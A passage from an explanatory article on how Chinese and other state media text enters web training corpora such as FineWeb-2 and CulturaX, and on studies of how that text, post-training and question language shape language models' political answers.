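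| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2 | 74.8 | 0.15 |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The multiplication changes how several languages compare. State media supply 6.8 per cent of the pages in both Khmer and Māori, but most of those Khmer pages come from controlled outlets, while all of those Māori pages come from independent broadcasters. Turkmen and Belarusian rank above Serbian for state media overall but below it for controlled media.

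A high share of state media usually reflects a shortage of other text in the language more than the amount a government publishes. FineWeb-2 has roughly 1.3 million state media pages in Chinese and only about 30,000 in Uyghur, but the Chinese pages are among 636 million others, while the Uyghur pages are among 166,000.

The 10.4 per cent figure for Uyghur is a minimum under the 2025 labels. None of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets rated independent, but 41.5 per cent come from outlets with no rating. If all of those outlets were state-controlled, the share would be 17.8 per cent. More than a third of the state media pages in Turkmen and Belarusian also come from unrated outlets, so the share could be as high as 8.3 per cent for Turkmen and 7.7 per cent for Belarusian.

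The table excludes languages with fewer than 100,000 pages, which have even less text than Uyghur and Tibetan. A government newspaper could make up a larger share of the text in some of those languages than in any language in the table.

The shares also depend on what the total includes. FineWeb-2 includes shops, forums, religious texts and everything else that passes its filters, and a two-line notice counts as one page, just as a long investigation does. For questions about politics, state media's share of news pages would be more useful. Li and colleagues say so but don't calculate it. It must be higher than state media's share of all pages, since state outlets publish mostly news.

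### The supplier is often another country

For several languages in the table, the state media text comes from abroad rather than from the speakers' own governments. Hausa is one of Nigeria's main languages, but Nigeria's state outlets have only 323 non-English pages in the dataset, compared with about 40,000 state media pages in Hausa. Nearly all of those Hausa pages come from independent public broadcasters, so those broadcasters must be mostly foreign.

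Turkmen has almost 20,000 state media pages, about 12,400 of them from controlled outlets. Turkmenistan's own outlets have fewer than 10,000 pages in all non-English languages combined. Even if all of those were in Turkmen, other countries' outlets would have supplied half of the Turkmen state media pages, and at least 2,400 of those from controlled outlets.

The published figures don't show which country's outlets supplied the approximately 17,300 Uyghur pages from controlled media. China's outlets have 419,000 non-English pages in the dataset and America's have 208,000, nearly all of them rated controlled, so either country could have supplied all 17,300. The source matters because the dataset counts Radio Free Asia as controlled, based on its parent agency's 2025 label, although its Uyghur reporters spent years exposing China's detention camps.

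Whether the count includes Radio Free Asia's Uyghur articles depends on how the search matched web addresses. Li and colleagues list the broadcaster under the address of its English section, but its Uyghur section is on the same website. A search for that exact address would have missed the Uyghur articles, but they describe their search as matching domains, meaning whole websites, which would include them.

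The 10.4 per cent may combine articles from Xinjiang's official press with articles that contradict them, so it doesn't measure how much Uyghur text Beijing controls. The dataset records the language and country of every article, so developers can separate the two groups and should do so before filtering Uyghur text. The same doubt applies to Tibetan, because Radio Free Asia also publishes in that language.

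### Counting copied wording

Waight and colleagues searched for Chinese-language state text by matching its wording, regardless of where it appeared. They compared 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with their two collections of state-coordinated text, which together contain about 730,000 articles.

Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program first divided each document into words. The researchers then listed every run of five consecutive words, and measured how far the lists for two documents overlapped with a formula called cosine similarity:

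$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_g a_g b_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g b_g^2}}$$

Here $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the number of times the five-word run *g* occurs in documents *a* and *b*, respectively. The score is 1 for identical documents and 0 for documents with no runs in common. If no run occurs more than once in the same document, the formula reduces to the number of shared runs divided by $\sqrt{mn}$, where *m* and *n* are the numbers of runs in the two documents.

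A pair counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2. If a state article has 504 words, and so 500 runs, a web page of the same length that copies a 104-word passage from it shares 100 runs and scores 100/500, which is just enough. A 2,504-word page that reprints a whole 104-word announcement also scores 0.2. The researchers set the threshold this low because pages in a crawl include menus, advertisements and other text around the article. In their checks, human readers generally suspected copying between matched documents.

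A match therefore shows that a page contains a lot of state wording. The state may not have written the page, and most matched pages are not exact reprints. The method also doesn't show which document copied the other, or whether both drew on a third.

The researchers found matches for 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent. The rate was about the same for pages that mention football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent for pages that mention political leaders and institutions. The top figure applies only to pages that contain all three of the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session". Few people outside official circles write that way, which makes the high rate less surprising. It still matters to anyone who asks a model what a plenary session decided, because nearly a quarter of the pages on the subject share the state's wording.

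The rate also varies among the five older collections combined in CulturaX. According to the project's own summary, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, it was highest in mC4, at 2.1 per cent. So two developers who both train on "Common Crawl" may end up with noticeably different amounts of state text.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64 per cent is 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's website. That comparison is uneven, because it counts state wording on any site but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found it in 0.13 per cent of documents. By this fairer measure, state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common as Wikipedia's, even though the two collections they searched for were about the same size.

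They also repeated the search on a 5 per cent sample of CulturaX, this time looking for matches with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts of the evening news on China's state television. Pages on sensitive subjects again matched more often than others. Pages about football and the weather matched more often than they had with the scripted articles, which is unsurprising because Xinhua covers those subjects too.

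### Why the figures for Chinese differ

By one method, 0.15 per cent of Chinese pages are state-controlled text. By the other, 1.64 per cent contain state-coordinated wording. The difference between FineWeb-2 and CulturaX may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from other sites republishing state text. Only 12.2 per cent of Waight and colleagues' matches were on known government or news sites, and counting only those would have reduced their figure to 0.2 per cent.

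That figure is close to Li and colleagues' partly by luck, because the two teams count different things. A Xinhua football report counts as state media because of its web address, but it counts as state-coordinated text only if its wording matches. The two counts also cover different places. Mainland China's outlets have 419,000 non-English pages in WorldStateMedia, less than 0.07 per cent of the Chinese total, so more than half of the state media pages in Chinese must come from elsewhere. Singapore and Taiwan, for instance, both have state outlets with many non-English pages.

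The result also depends on the list of addresses. Li and colleagues have 1,183 for the whole world, while Waight and colleagues listed 3,383 news websites for mainland China alone. Waight and colleagues also counted pages on government websites, which State Media Monitor doesn't rate because they aren't media. Pages from the central and local governments and from a court website make up 1.65 per cent of Chinese CulturaX, which is close to the match rate only by coincidence.

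Government websites and the 3,383 news sites together make up 7.64 per cent of Chinese documents, which is the broadest estimate. Many of those news sites are commercial, but commercial newspapers print state scripts too. The Chinese state's share of Chinese text therefore ranges from less than 0.1 per cent to nearly 8 per cent, depending on what counts as state text. The match rate is probably the most useful of these numbers for a developer, because it captures wording that the state chose and that appears many times in a model's training text.

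No one has searched for copied wording on this scale in Uyghur, Turkmen or Belarusian. If official phrases spread through ordinary websites in those languages as they do in Chinese, the figures in the table are too low. Even for Chinese, Waight and colleagues consider their match rate an underestimate, because their two collections contain only some of the text that the state directs and almost none of what it influences indirectly.

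### Why state text is easy to collect

Commercial newspapers make their money from readers and advertisers, and crawlers bring them neither. Many papers have therefore put their articles behind paywalls, and some, including the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work without payment. A state outlet with a government budget can afford to give its articles away, and usually wants as many people as possible to read them. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned media have escaped the financial pressure that has weakened the press in many democracies, which may help explain why they often have no paywalls.

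State outlets also publish a lot. Serbia has about 6.6 million people, but its state media have 991,000 non-English pages in WorldStateMedia, more than Finland's or Norway's. Belarus, with 9 million people, has 852,000. Russia's outlets have the most non-English pages of any country. They also have 8.26 million English pages, second only to the United States.

Other websites multiply this output by republishing it. In Waight and colleagues' study, the ten websites with the most matches include those of Xinhua, *People's Daily* and a party publisher, but also those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a service for reading novels. Together the ten sites hold only about 1 per cent of the matched documents. The rest are spread across so many Chinese websites that blocking a few dozen addresses would remove hardly any of them.

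Some of these sites belong to outlets that must print what the authorities send them. Waight and colleagues think the gradual spread of standard official phrases is the more common cause. For example, a company reporting on its staff's political study session will use the party's set phrases without being ordered to. CulturaX's makers had already removed duplicate documents, but that doesn't remove a paragraph of official prose from an otherwise original page.

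Pages that stay online unchanged have a further advantage in English because they can be included more than once. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on text deduplicated across crawls performed worse. The 79 million English articles in WorldStateMedia come from 21 million distinct addresses, so the average article appears almost four times. When Li and colleagues compared 3,000 repeated articles, 59 per cent were identical, and the others differed only in details such as headers and page layout. Articles repeat much less in the other languages, where 39 million articles come from 37 million addresses.

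Like state-controlled media, public broadcasters such as the BBC publish without paywalls. In languages like Māori and Hausa, this has given models a useful supply of independent text. That supply now depends on whether the broadcasters allow web crawlers.

### Independent publishers leave the crawl

A publisher can block crawlers by listing them in a file on its website, which Common Crawl's software obeys. In English FineWeb, state-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in the mid-2013 crawl to 93 per cent by mid-2025, which suggests that many public broadcasters have blocked the crawler.

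That sounds as if governments had flooded the English web, but the page counts tell a different story. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages over those years. Combining these figures with the controlled and independent shares gives the following rough counts:

| Pages per million in English FineWeb | Mid-2013 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From controlled outlets | 1,400 | 1,800 |
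| From independent outlets | 2,200 | 110 |

State-controlled outlets have grown only slightly as a share of the English web, while independent outlets have almost disappeared from it, or at least from the part that crawlers collect.

The controlled share rose in two steps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady, and the share rose to around 60 per cent. In the second step, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. The share went from about 70 per cent in late 2023 to 81 per cent in early 2024, then to 93 per cent during the first half of 2025.

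Li and colleagues attribute the second step to publishers opting out. They infer this from the page counts and did not check the publishers' instructions to crawlers, so a change in Common Crawl's choice of sites or in FineWeb's filters could have contributed. Opting out is still the most likely explanation, because a general change in crawling should have affected both kinds of outlet.

The figures depend somewhat on how outlets are labelled. Under State Media Monitor's 2022 ratings, which still classed Voice of America as independent, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. The researchers' list contains only current web addresses, so it may miss pages from the early years at addresses that outlets have since abandoned.

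Broadcasters that block crawlers remove little independent text from English training data, because state media have never made up more than about 0.6 per cent of a crawl and most English-language journalism is private. But if the broadcasters that write in Hausa or Māori blocked crawlers from all their pages, up to 7 per cent of the text in those languages could disappear from future crawls. The figures for languages other than English stop in mid-2024 and don't distinguish between years, so they can't show whether this has begun.

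Publishers that block crawlers have good reasons to do so, and none of them intends to give governments a larger share of the training text. But the outlets that still allow crawling are increasingly those that don't need to earn money from their articles, so a developer who respects every refusal will end up with a higher share of state-controlled news sources than one who ignores them.

### The cuts to Radio Free Asia and Voice of America

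Tibetan and Uyghur lost independent text more abruptly. Radio Free Asia had long published news in both languages without Chinese government approval, as had Voice of America in Tibetan. On 15 March 2025 the U.S. Agency for Global Media ended Radio Free Asia's grant. Within three weeks, Radio Free Asia's shortwave broadcasts in Tibetan had stopped and those in Uyghur had been greatly reduced, according to its report *RFA radio transmissions to China, Tibet halted* (2025).

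The decision that mattered more for written text came on 2 May, when Radio Free Asia announced that both services would stop publishing new material by the end of the month (*RFA announces mass layoffs, shutdown of major language services*, 2025). It described the Uyghur service as the only independent one in the world. Mamatjan Juma, the service's former deputy director, said in an interview that only one member of its staff remained (OPB, *Radio Free Asia lays off most of its staff*, 2025). That autumn, during a federal government shutdown, Radio Free Asia also halted its remaining editorial work, the German broadcaster DW reported.

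Some of this work has since resumed. In a statement on its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, Radio Free Asia (2026) said it had kept its language teams working on contract over the past year. They mostly make podcasts, short videos and social media posts. They have also published some articles, including one in the Uyghur section in February 2026 about prisoners' children who drop out of school. The broadcaster is now hiring permanent staff under a two-year plan that starts with the Korean and Mandarin desks and leaves the others, including Tibetan and Uyghur, for later.

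The Tibetan services were still not at full strength in November 2026, when the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group in Washington, called for them to be fully restored. Its president, Tencho Gyatso, spoke of a "widening information vacuum" in Tibet as Chinese state media expanded their Tibetan programming, according to Tibetan Review's *Full restoration, strengthening urged for US-funded Tibetan broadcast services* (2026).

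Shortwave radio registrations provide some evidence of that expansion. Bongiovanni's *China boosts radio coverage in Tibet and Xinjiang as US-backed voices fade* reports that China National Radio registered 17 Tibetan programmes for the winter of 2025–26, up from 16 the previous summer and one in the summer of 2024. These numbers come from an international frequency register, and broadcasters sometimes register more than they use. Bongiovanni also cautions that a direct link with the American cuts is hard to verify. Beijing generally promotes Mandarin among minorities, but a senior propaganda official said that programmes in their own languages help the leader's thoughts reach their hearts "like a shower of honey".

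Radio programmes don't enter a text corpus unless someone transcribes them, so none of this shows that Chinese state text in Tibetan has grown. Radio Free Asia's new podcasts and videos likewise add little text for a model to train on. Neither corpus study can measure the effect of the cuts, because FineWeb-2 ends in mid-2024 and CulturaX ends earlier.

The cuts reduced the flow of new text. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so the articles it collected before May 2025 remain available to developers, and a model can still learn from them how Radio Free Asia reported on the camps in Xinjiang. Training data will contain far less independent Uyghur writing about events since then, and the imbalance will grow for as long as Chinese outlets keep publishing and the Uyghur desk has not resumed.

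A new count might show the loss of Radio Free Asia's Uyghur articles as a fall in state-controlled text. State Media Monitor kept the U.S. Agency for Global Media in its State-Controlled category in 2026, and researchers would get this result if they again applied the agency's label to Radio Free Asia.

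## How does the slant of a text get into a model?

During pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the proportions in its training text. If most pages on a subject describe it one way, the model will probably describe it that way too, even if those pages are a tiny part of the corpus. A government can therefore affect what a model writes about the country's politics without supplying much of the text in the language. Experiments support this account, although post-training can weaken, hide or outweigh what a model learned from its corpus.

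### Matching the proportions in the text

An example with invented numbers shows why. A corpus has a million pages in one language, and 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, contain state wording. Only 100 pages discuss the country's parliament. On 60 of these, the words "The parliament is" lead to "the voice of the people", and on the other 40 they lead to "a rubber stamp". The model has to divide its probability between the two endings, giving *p* to the first and 1 − *p* to the second. Its average error over the 100 pages is

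$$E(p) = -0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p)$$

Training moves *p* towards the value with the lowest error, where the slope of *E* is zero. At that point 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6.

| Probability of "the voice of the people" | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.77 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 |

The best prediction equals the state's share of pages about the parliament, which is 60 per cent. A model that predicted the state's 1 per cent share of the whole corpus would have about four times the error. Adding a million pages of recipes would halve the state's share of the corpus but wouldn't change its share of pages about the parliament. For the same reason, the high match rate for Chinese pages on party plenary sessions is a better guide to what a model learns about those sessions than the rate for all Chinese pages.

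A model's answers can be more one-sided than its training text. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but a developer can make the software take the most probable token every time. A view found in 60 per cent of the training pages on a topic would then appear in every answer.

The example also shows why small languages are more exposed. If a news agency published another 100 pages praising the parliament, the state's share would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. In a language with 100,000 pages on the subject, another 100 pages would barely change the state's share.

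A language model uses the same parameters for every topic, so pages about courts or elections also affect what it writes about a parliament. A question that uses official terms also makes an official-sounding answer more likely, because those terms mostly appear alongside other official terms in the training text.

The language of the question matters for the same reason. A sentence in Uyghur is nearly always followed by more Uyghur, so a model learns how to continue it mostly from Uyghur pages. The same model can therefore learn one set of proportions from Uyghur pages and another from English ones. The separation is incomplete because the languages share parameters. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research which found that some parameters mattered mainly for particular groups of languages, and that models gave more consistent factual answers across languages with overlapping vocabulary.

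### Why set phrases stick

Repetition gives official prose a further advantage. Newspapers that print a government script all use the same words, while critics of a parliament each word their criticism differently. If 30 pages contain the same official sentence and 70 pages each contain a different criticism, the official sentence is still the most probable single sentence, even though it appears on a minority of the pages. This example somewhat overstates the advantage, because models also learn that differently worded criticisms have something in common.

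Set phrases are also easy to predict. After the first few words of a slogan, only one continuation is likely, and every copy adjusts the model's parameters in the same direction. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of a particular kind of content and words its key ideas consistently. They don't think this is limited to propaganda, and in a smaller study of public information about vaccine schedules, they found signs that other institutions can influence models too.

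In January 2025, the researchers tested whether five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic had learned Chinese state phrases. They used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and another 1,000 that best distinguished the other pages. They then gave each model the first ten words of a sequence and compared its continuation with the real ending. They scored the difference by edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They counted a continuation as memorised if it scored below 0.4, a threshold they chose after checking examples by hand.

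The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases. One of these phrases lists party slogans, including the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". When given the first half of this phrase, a model reproduced the rest word for word.

The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary web phrases. This comparison is demanding because many of the ordinary phrases are legal notices found on a great many Chinese websites, such as the statement that a site doesn't endorse the articles it republishes. The state phrases were also less predictable by the researchers' measure, so the models didn't complete them merely because they were easier to guess. Waight and colleagues report replicating the result with the newest models available when the paper came out in May 2026.

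They chose these phrases because they were common and distinctive, so the rates are a poor measure of how much of an ordinary article a model remembers. To measure that, they took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and picked three consecutive sentences at random from each. The five models produced only 50 close matches in total. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of these, matching 0.4 per cent of the passages.

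Several of the 50 are telegrams of condolence from Xi Jinping, such as one sent after the 2020 explosion in Beirut. These telegrams hardly vary, so a model could have pieced together the ending of one from others. The test is good evidence that state wording was in the training data, but it can't show which website it came from. Nor does it show a change in the opinions the models express, because a model can complete a slogan from its first half and still criticise the party when asked about it.

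### Adding state news to a model

The cleanest way to measure how state text changes a model's opinions would be to train a large model twice, once with the text and once without. Because that is too expensive, Waight and colleagues instead continued pretraining an existing model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so its training data probably included almost no Chinese state-coordinated text.

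The researchers trained three copies of Llama 2, each on a different kind of Chinese text. The first received newspaper articles that followed a government script. The second received unscripted articles from the same set of newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third received general web pages from CulturaX, excluding those that shared much wording with state-coordinated text. Each copy trained on 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They then gave every version, along with the original Llama 2, the same post-training on 6,706 instructions, most of them in English.

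The researchers asked each version of the model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favourable to China. When a version had been trained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, GPT-4o chose its answer almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half if the added text had made no difference. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the added text came to no more than 3.3 million tokens, whereas full pretraining uses trillions.

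All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to China, which suggests that part of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind. The scripted news had a larger effect than the other two, including the other newspaper articles, which also came from the state-controlled press. So the official script had an effect beyond the choice of subject, although the topic categories were broad and some differences in content remained.

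The answers to two of the questions, shortened here, give an idea of the changes after 64,000 examples:

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are China's local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Other newspaper articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence the results |
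| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads it | Yes, and China has a multi-party system |

The answers about elections show a less clear pattern than those about autocracy. The model trained on the other newspaper articles mentioned more problems than the original model did, while the one trained on general web text gave a favourable and misleading answer. Individual answers vary widely, so the comparison across all 144 questions is more reliable. That comparison counts how often an answer became more favourable, even slightly. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own, scripted news again produced the largest increase in favourable answers.

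The effect spread to other languages. It was largest when the researchers asked in Chinese, including in traditional characters, which the training articles didn't use. Answers in Japanese also changed substantially, and answers in Korean somewhat less. English, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese were less affected. Waight and colleagues attribute this order to shared tokens, since Japanese uses many Chinese characters. But Japanese also shares much of its political vocabulary with Chinese, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Von Rad and colleagues found that changing the tokenizer barely affected how much one language helped a model learn another, which suggests that shared tokens may not explain all of the spillover.

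The main result also held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and when they limited how much the added training could change the model.

### How far the experiment carries over

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of state text on a commercial model's Chinese. Models tend to retain more from the last text they trained on than from earlier text, because each new adjustment can overwrite older ones. In the experiment, the state articles came last, whereas in ordinary pretraining they would be mixed with everything else. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have measured its strength in commercial systems.

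The original Llama 2 also had little Chinese text in its training data to offset the new articles. By the frequency argument, a few thousand articles would make up a large share of all the Chinese political writing it had processed. A commercial model trains on much more Chinese text, so the same articles would change the proportions far less. The experiment more closely resembles training in a language such as Uyghur or Turkmen, where a model has little other text on the subject. It is a particularly useful warning for developers who plan to improve a model in a small language by continuing its pretraining on whatever news they can find.

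The language of post-training alone can also change how much of the slant appears in answers. When the researchers translated the 6,706 instructions into Chinese without otherwise changing them, the effect of all three kinds of text became smaller. Commercial post-training is far more extensive and may reduce the slant further, but most of it is in English, so it may have less effect in other languages.

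### What happens when text is missing

Censorship can also raise the favourable share, by removing critical pages. In the invented example, 60 pages praise the parliament and 40 criticise it. If a censor deletes 30 of the critical pages, the favourable share rises from 60 to 86 per cent. To get the same result by publishing, the government would need another 180 favourable pages. Deletion is particularly effective when few critical pages exist.

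Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, looked for this effect by comparing Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since May 2015, with its main substitute, Baidu Baike. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia. It reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown in Beijing, and returned an error when the researchers tried to create a page on the movement that preceded it.

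The study used word embeddings, an older technique than large language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, in this case 300, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. To measure how favourably a corpus treats a word *t*, Yang and Roberts calculated

$$s(t) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(t,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(t,b)$$

where *A* is a set of positive words and *B* a set of negative ones. If "democracy" appears in contexts more like those of "stability" than those of "chaos", its score is positive. They used two pairs of word sets. One contrasted stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, a theme of party propaganda. The other came from a general dictionary of praise and criticism.

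The table shows the average score in Baidu Baike minus the average score in Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favourable. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Subject | Stability and chaos | Praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
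| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences fit the party's views, and embeddings made from *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way. However, the general dictionary showed no clear difference for freedom or collective action.

The 18 activists and dissidents in the bottom row are the most informative exception. Baidu Baike associated them more with chaos, but also more with general words of praise. Yang and Roberts suggest that the encyclopedia contains too little about these people to give their names a clear association. Two thirds of them had more linked pages on Wikipedia, although it is much smaller. Scarcity may not fully explain the result, because the difference in praise was larger than chance would usually produce. Still,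 censoring a person seems to have a different effect from censoring an opinion, which strengthens the opposing view. Removing nearly every mention of a person leaves a model with little to learn about them.

The researchers also tested whether these differences would affect a practical task. They trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same examples each time and changing only the embeddings. With Baidu Baike, the programs rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively than with Wikipedia, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. One program gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, although human readers and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive. Overall accuracy was almost the same, with the best program scoring 82.8 per cent with Baidu Baike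 and 81.6 per cent with Wikipedia, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed the slant.

Yang and Roberts don't attribute every difference to censorship, because Baidu Baike and Wikipedia also have different contributors and readers. Censorship also affects who is willing to edit and what they know, so its full influence is hard to isolate. Embeddings are much simpler than today's models, but both learn from which words appear together, so the same omissions would affect both.

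### Following political slant through training

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested the same mechanism with partisan English text in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and Reddit forums. They then scored each model on the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to place people between −10 and 10 on economic and social issues.

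The models' political leanings generally shifted toward those of the added text. After training on left-leaning Reddit forums, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most changes were much smaller. On average, training on news moved RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points, and training on Reddit moved it by 1.60. Training for longer on more partisan text did not produce an extremist model.

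These modest shifts can't be compared directly with the nearly 80 per cent in the Llama experiment, which is the percentage of answers that were more favourable. Many slight changes in the same direction can make that percentage high and still move a compass score very little. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had also already trained on a large amount of English writing about politics, so a new collection changed the proportions less than in the Llama experiment, and the partisan articles didn't follow a common script.

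*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines the text that developers originally used to train three models with public training data, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers sampled documents and used other language models to classify the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They calculated a dataset's stance on an issue by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones, then dividing by the total of both. If 80 documents supported a policy and 20 opposed it, the stance would be 0.6.

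The researchers measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They varied the wording and instructions and collected 2,160 answers to each statement from each model. The models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after its first stage.

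These correlations are weaker evidence of cause and effect than they first appear, because each rests on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets also have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's training data nearly as well as Falcon's own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove causation. OLMo's political direction was visible before post-training, which is more useful evidence because it suggests that post-training didn't create it.

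Post-training probably strengthened the slant. Only about 2.5 per cent of the post-training documents took a political side, compared with 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, but a larger share of those leaned left. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one in pretraining and by four or six to one in post-training. A small amount of post-training text could therefore reinforce a slant that a model had already learned.

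### Does post-training create the slant instead?

The strongest evidence that a model's opinions do not simply follow from its training corpus comes from Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared seven open-weight models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, before and after post-training. The models read short accounts of imaginary disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order so that neither would affect the result.

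The researchers measured each preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two choices. Zero is neutral, +1 means the model favours China by about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table shows the Chinese models' scores when the researchers asked in English.

| Model and developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
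| Baichuan 2, Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4, Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5, 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from nearly neutral to strongly favourable towards China, while all three Western models moved against China. In all, six of the seven models shifted in the direction one might expect from the developer's nationality, but with only seven models, that could be chance. The result for GLM is also uncertain, because its supposedly untouched version may already have been trained on some post-training data.

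Qwen's preference for China extended to an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, which it favoured over one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland. Its training text can't have described Zhaodong, so this looks more like a general leaning than the recall of official phrases about particular subjects. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference for China but didn't remove it.

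Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Their results are evidence against the idea that a Chinese developer's pretraining data automatically makes a model side with China. But they don't rule out that state text slants a model's answers on narrower subjects. The test excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and had no questions about leaders or party institutions, where state wording is most common. A question about an imaginary airspace dispute is unlikely to elicit that wording. Bladon and Bent also accept that a model may have preferences before post-training that a forced choice between two letters doesn't reveal.

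Their own figures contain a hint of such preferences. Before post-training, all seven models were more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese than in English. In the five models with the most reliable readings, the difference was between 0.06 and 0.32, which multiplies the odds by at most about 1.4. After post-training, the average effect of switching to Chinese was not clearly larger. A small language effect therefore seems to come from pretraining, as the frequency argument predicts. But it could also come from the translation, because Claude translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua.

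All seven models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so larger commercial ones may behave differently. The developers disclose too little about post-training to show whether Alibaba intended Qwen's preference or produced it by accident while training the model to be helpful. Bladon and Bent recommend tests on models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training, as OLMo's do. But OLMo 3 was trained mostly on English text, so an equivalent test of state media would need an open model trained on plenty of text in a language like Chinese, once with the state's articles and once without them.

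## Do chatbots favour a government when asked in its language?

Commercial chatbots tend to describe a government more favourably in its country's language than in English, mainly where the press is not free. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China generally doesn't count as one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'" (ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*, 2026).

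Waight and colleagues found the same tendency across hundreds of questions. Their audits are good evidence that answers differ between languages, but the cause is harder to establish.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

In November 2023, Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. They asked each question in both Chinese and English. The questions included whether Xi Jinping is a good leader, whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp" and whether Germany is a democracy.

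Nine research assistants who were fluent in Chinese then compared the two answers and chose the one that reflected better on its subject. The researchers had translated one answer into the language of the other, so the raters didn't know which was which. The raters chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time for the 70 questions about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time for 191 questions about other countries.

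A referee for *Nature*, which published the study, asked how the raters decided which answer was more positive. The raters had no written definition, so they relied on their knowledge of Chinese politics and guessed when they saw no difference. Random guesses push a result towards 50 per cent, so they would have made a real difference look smaller rather than created a false one. As in the Llama experiment, however, the percentage doesn't show how much more positive the answers were.

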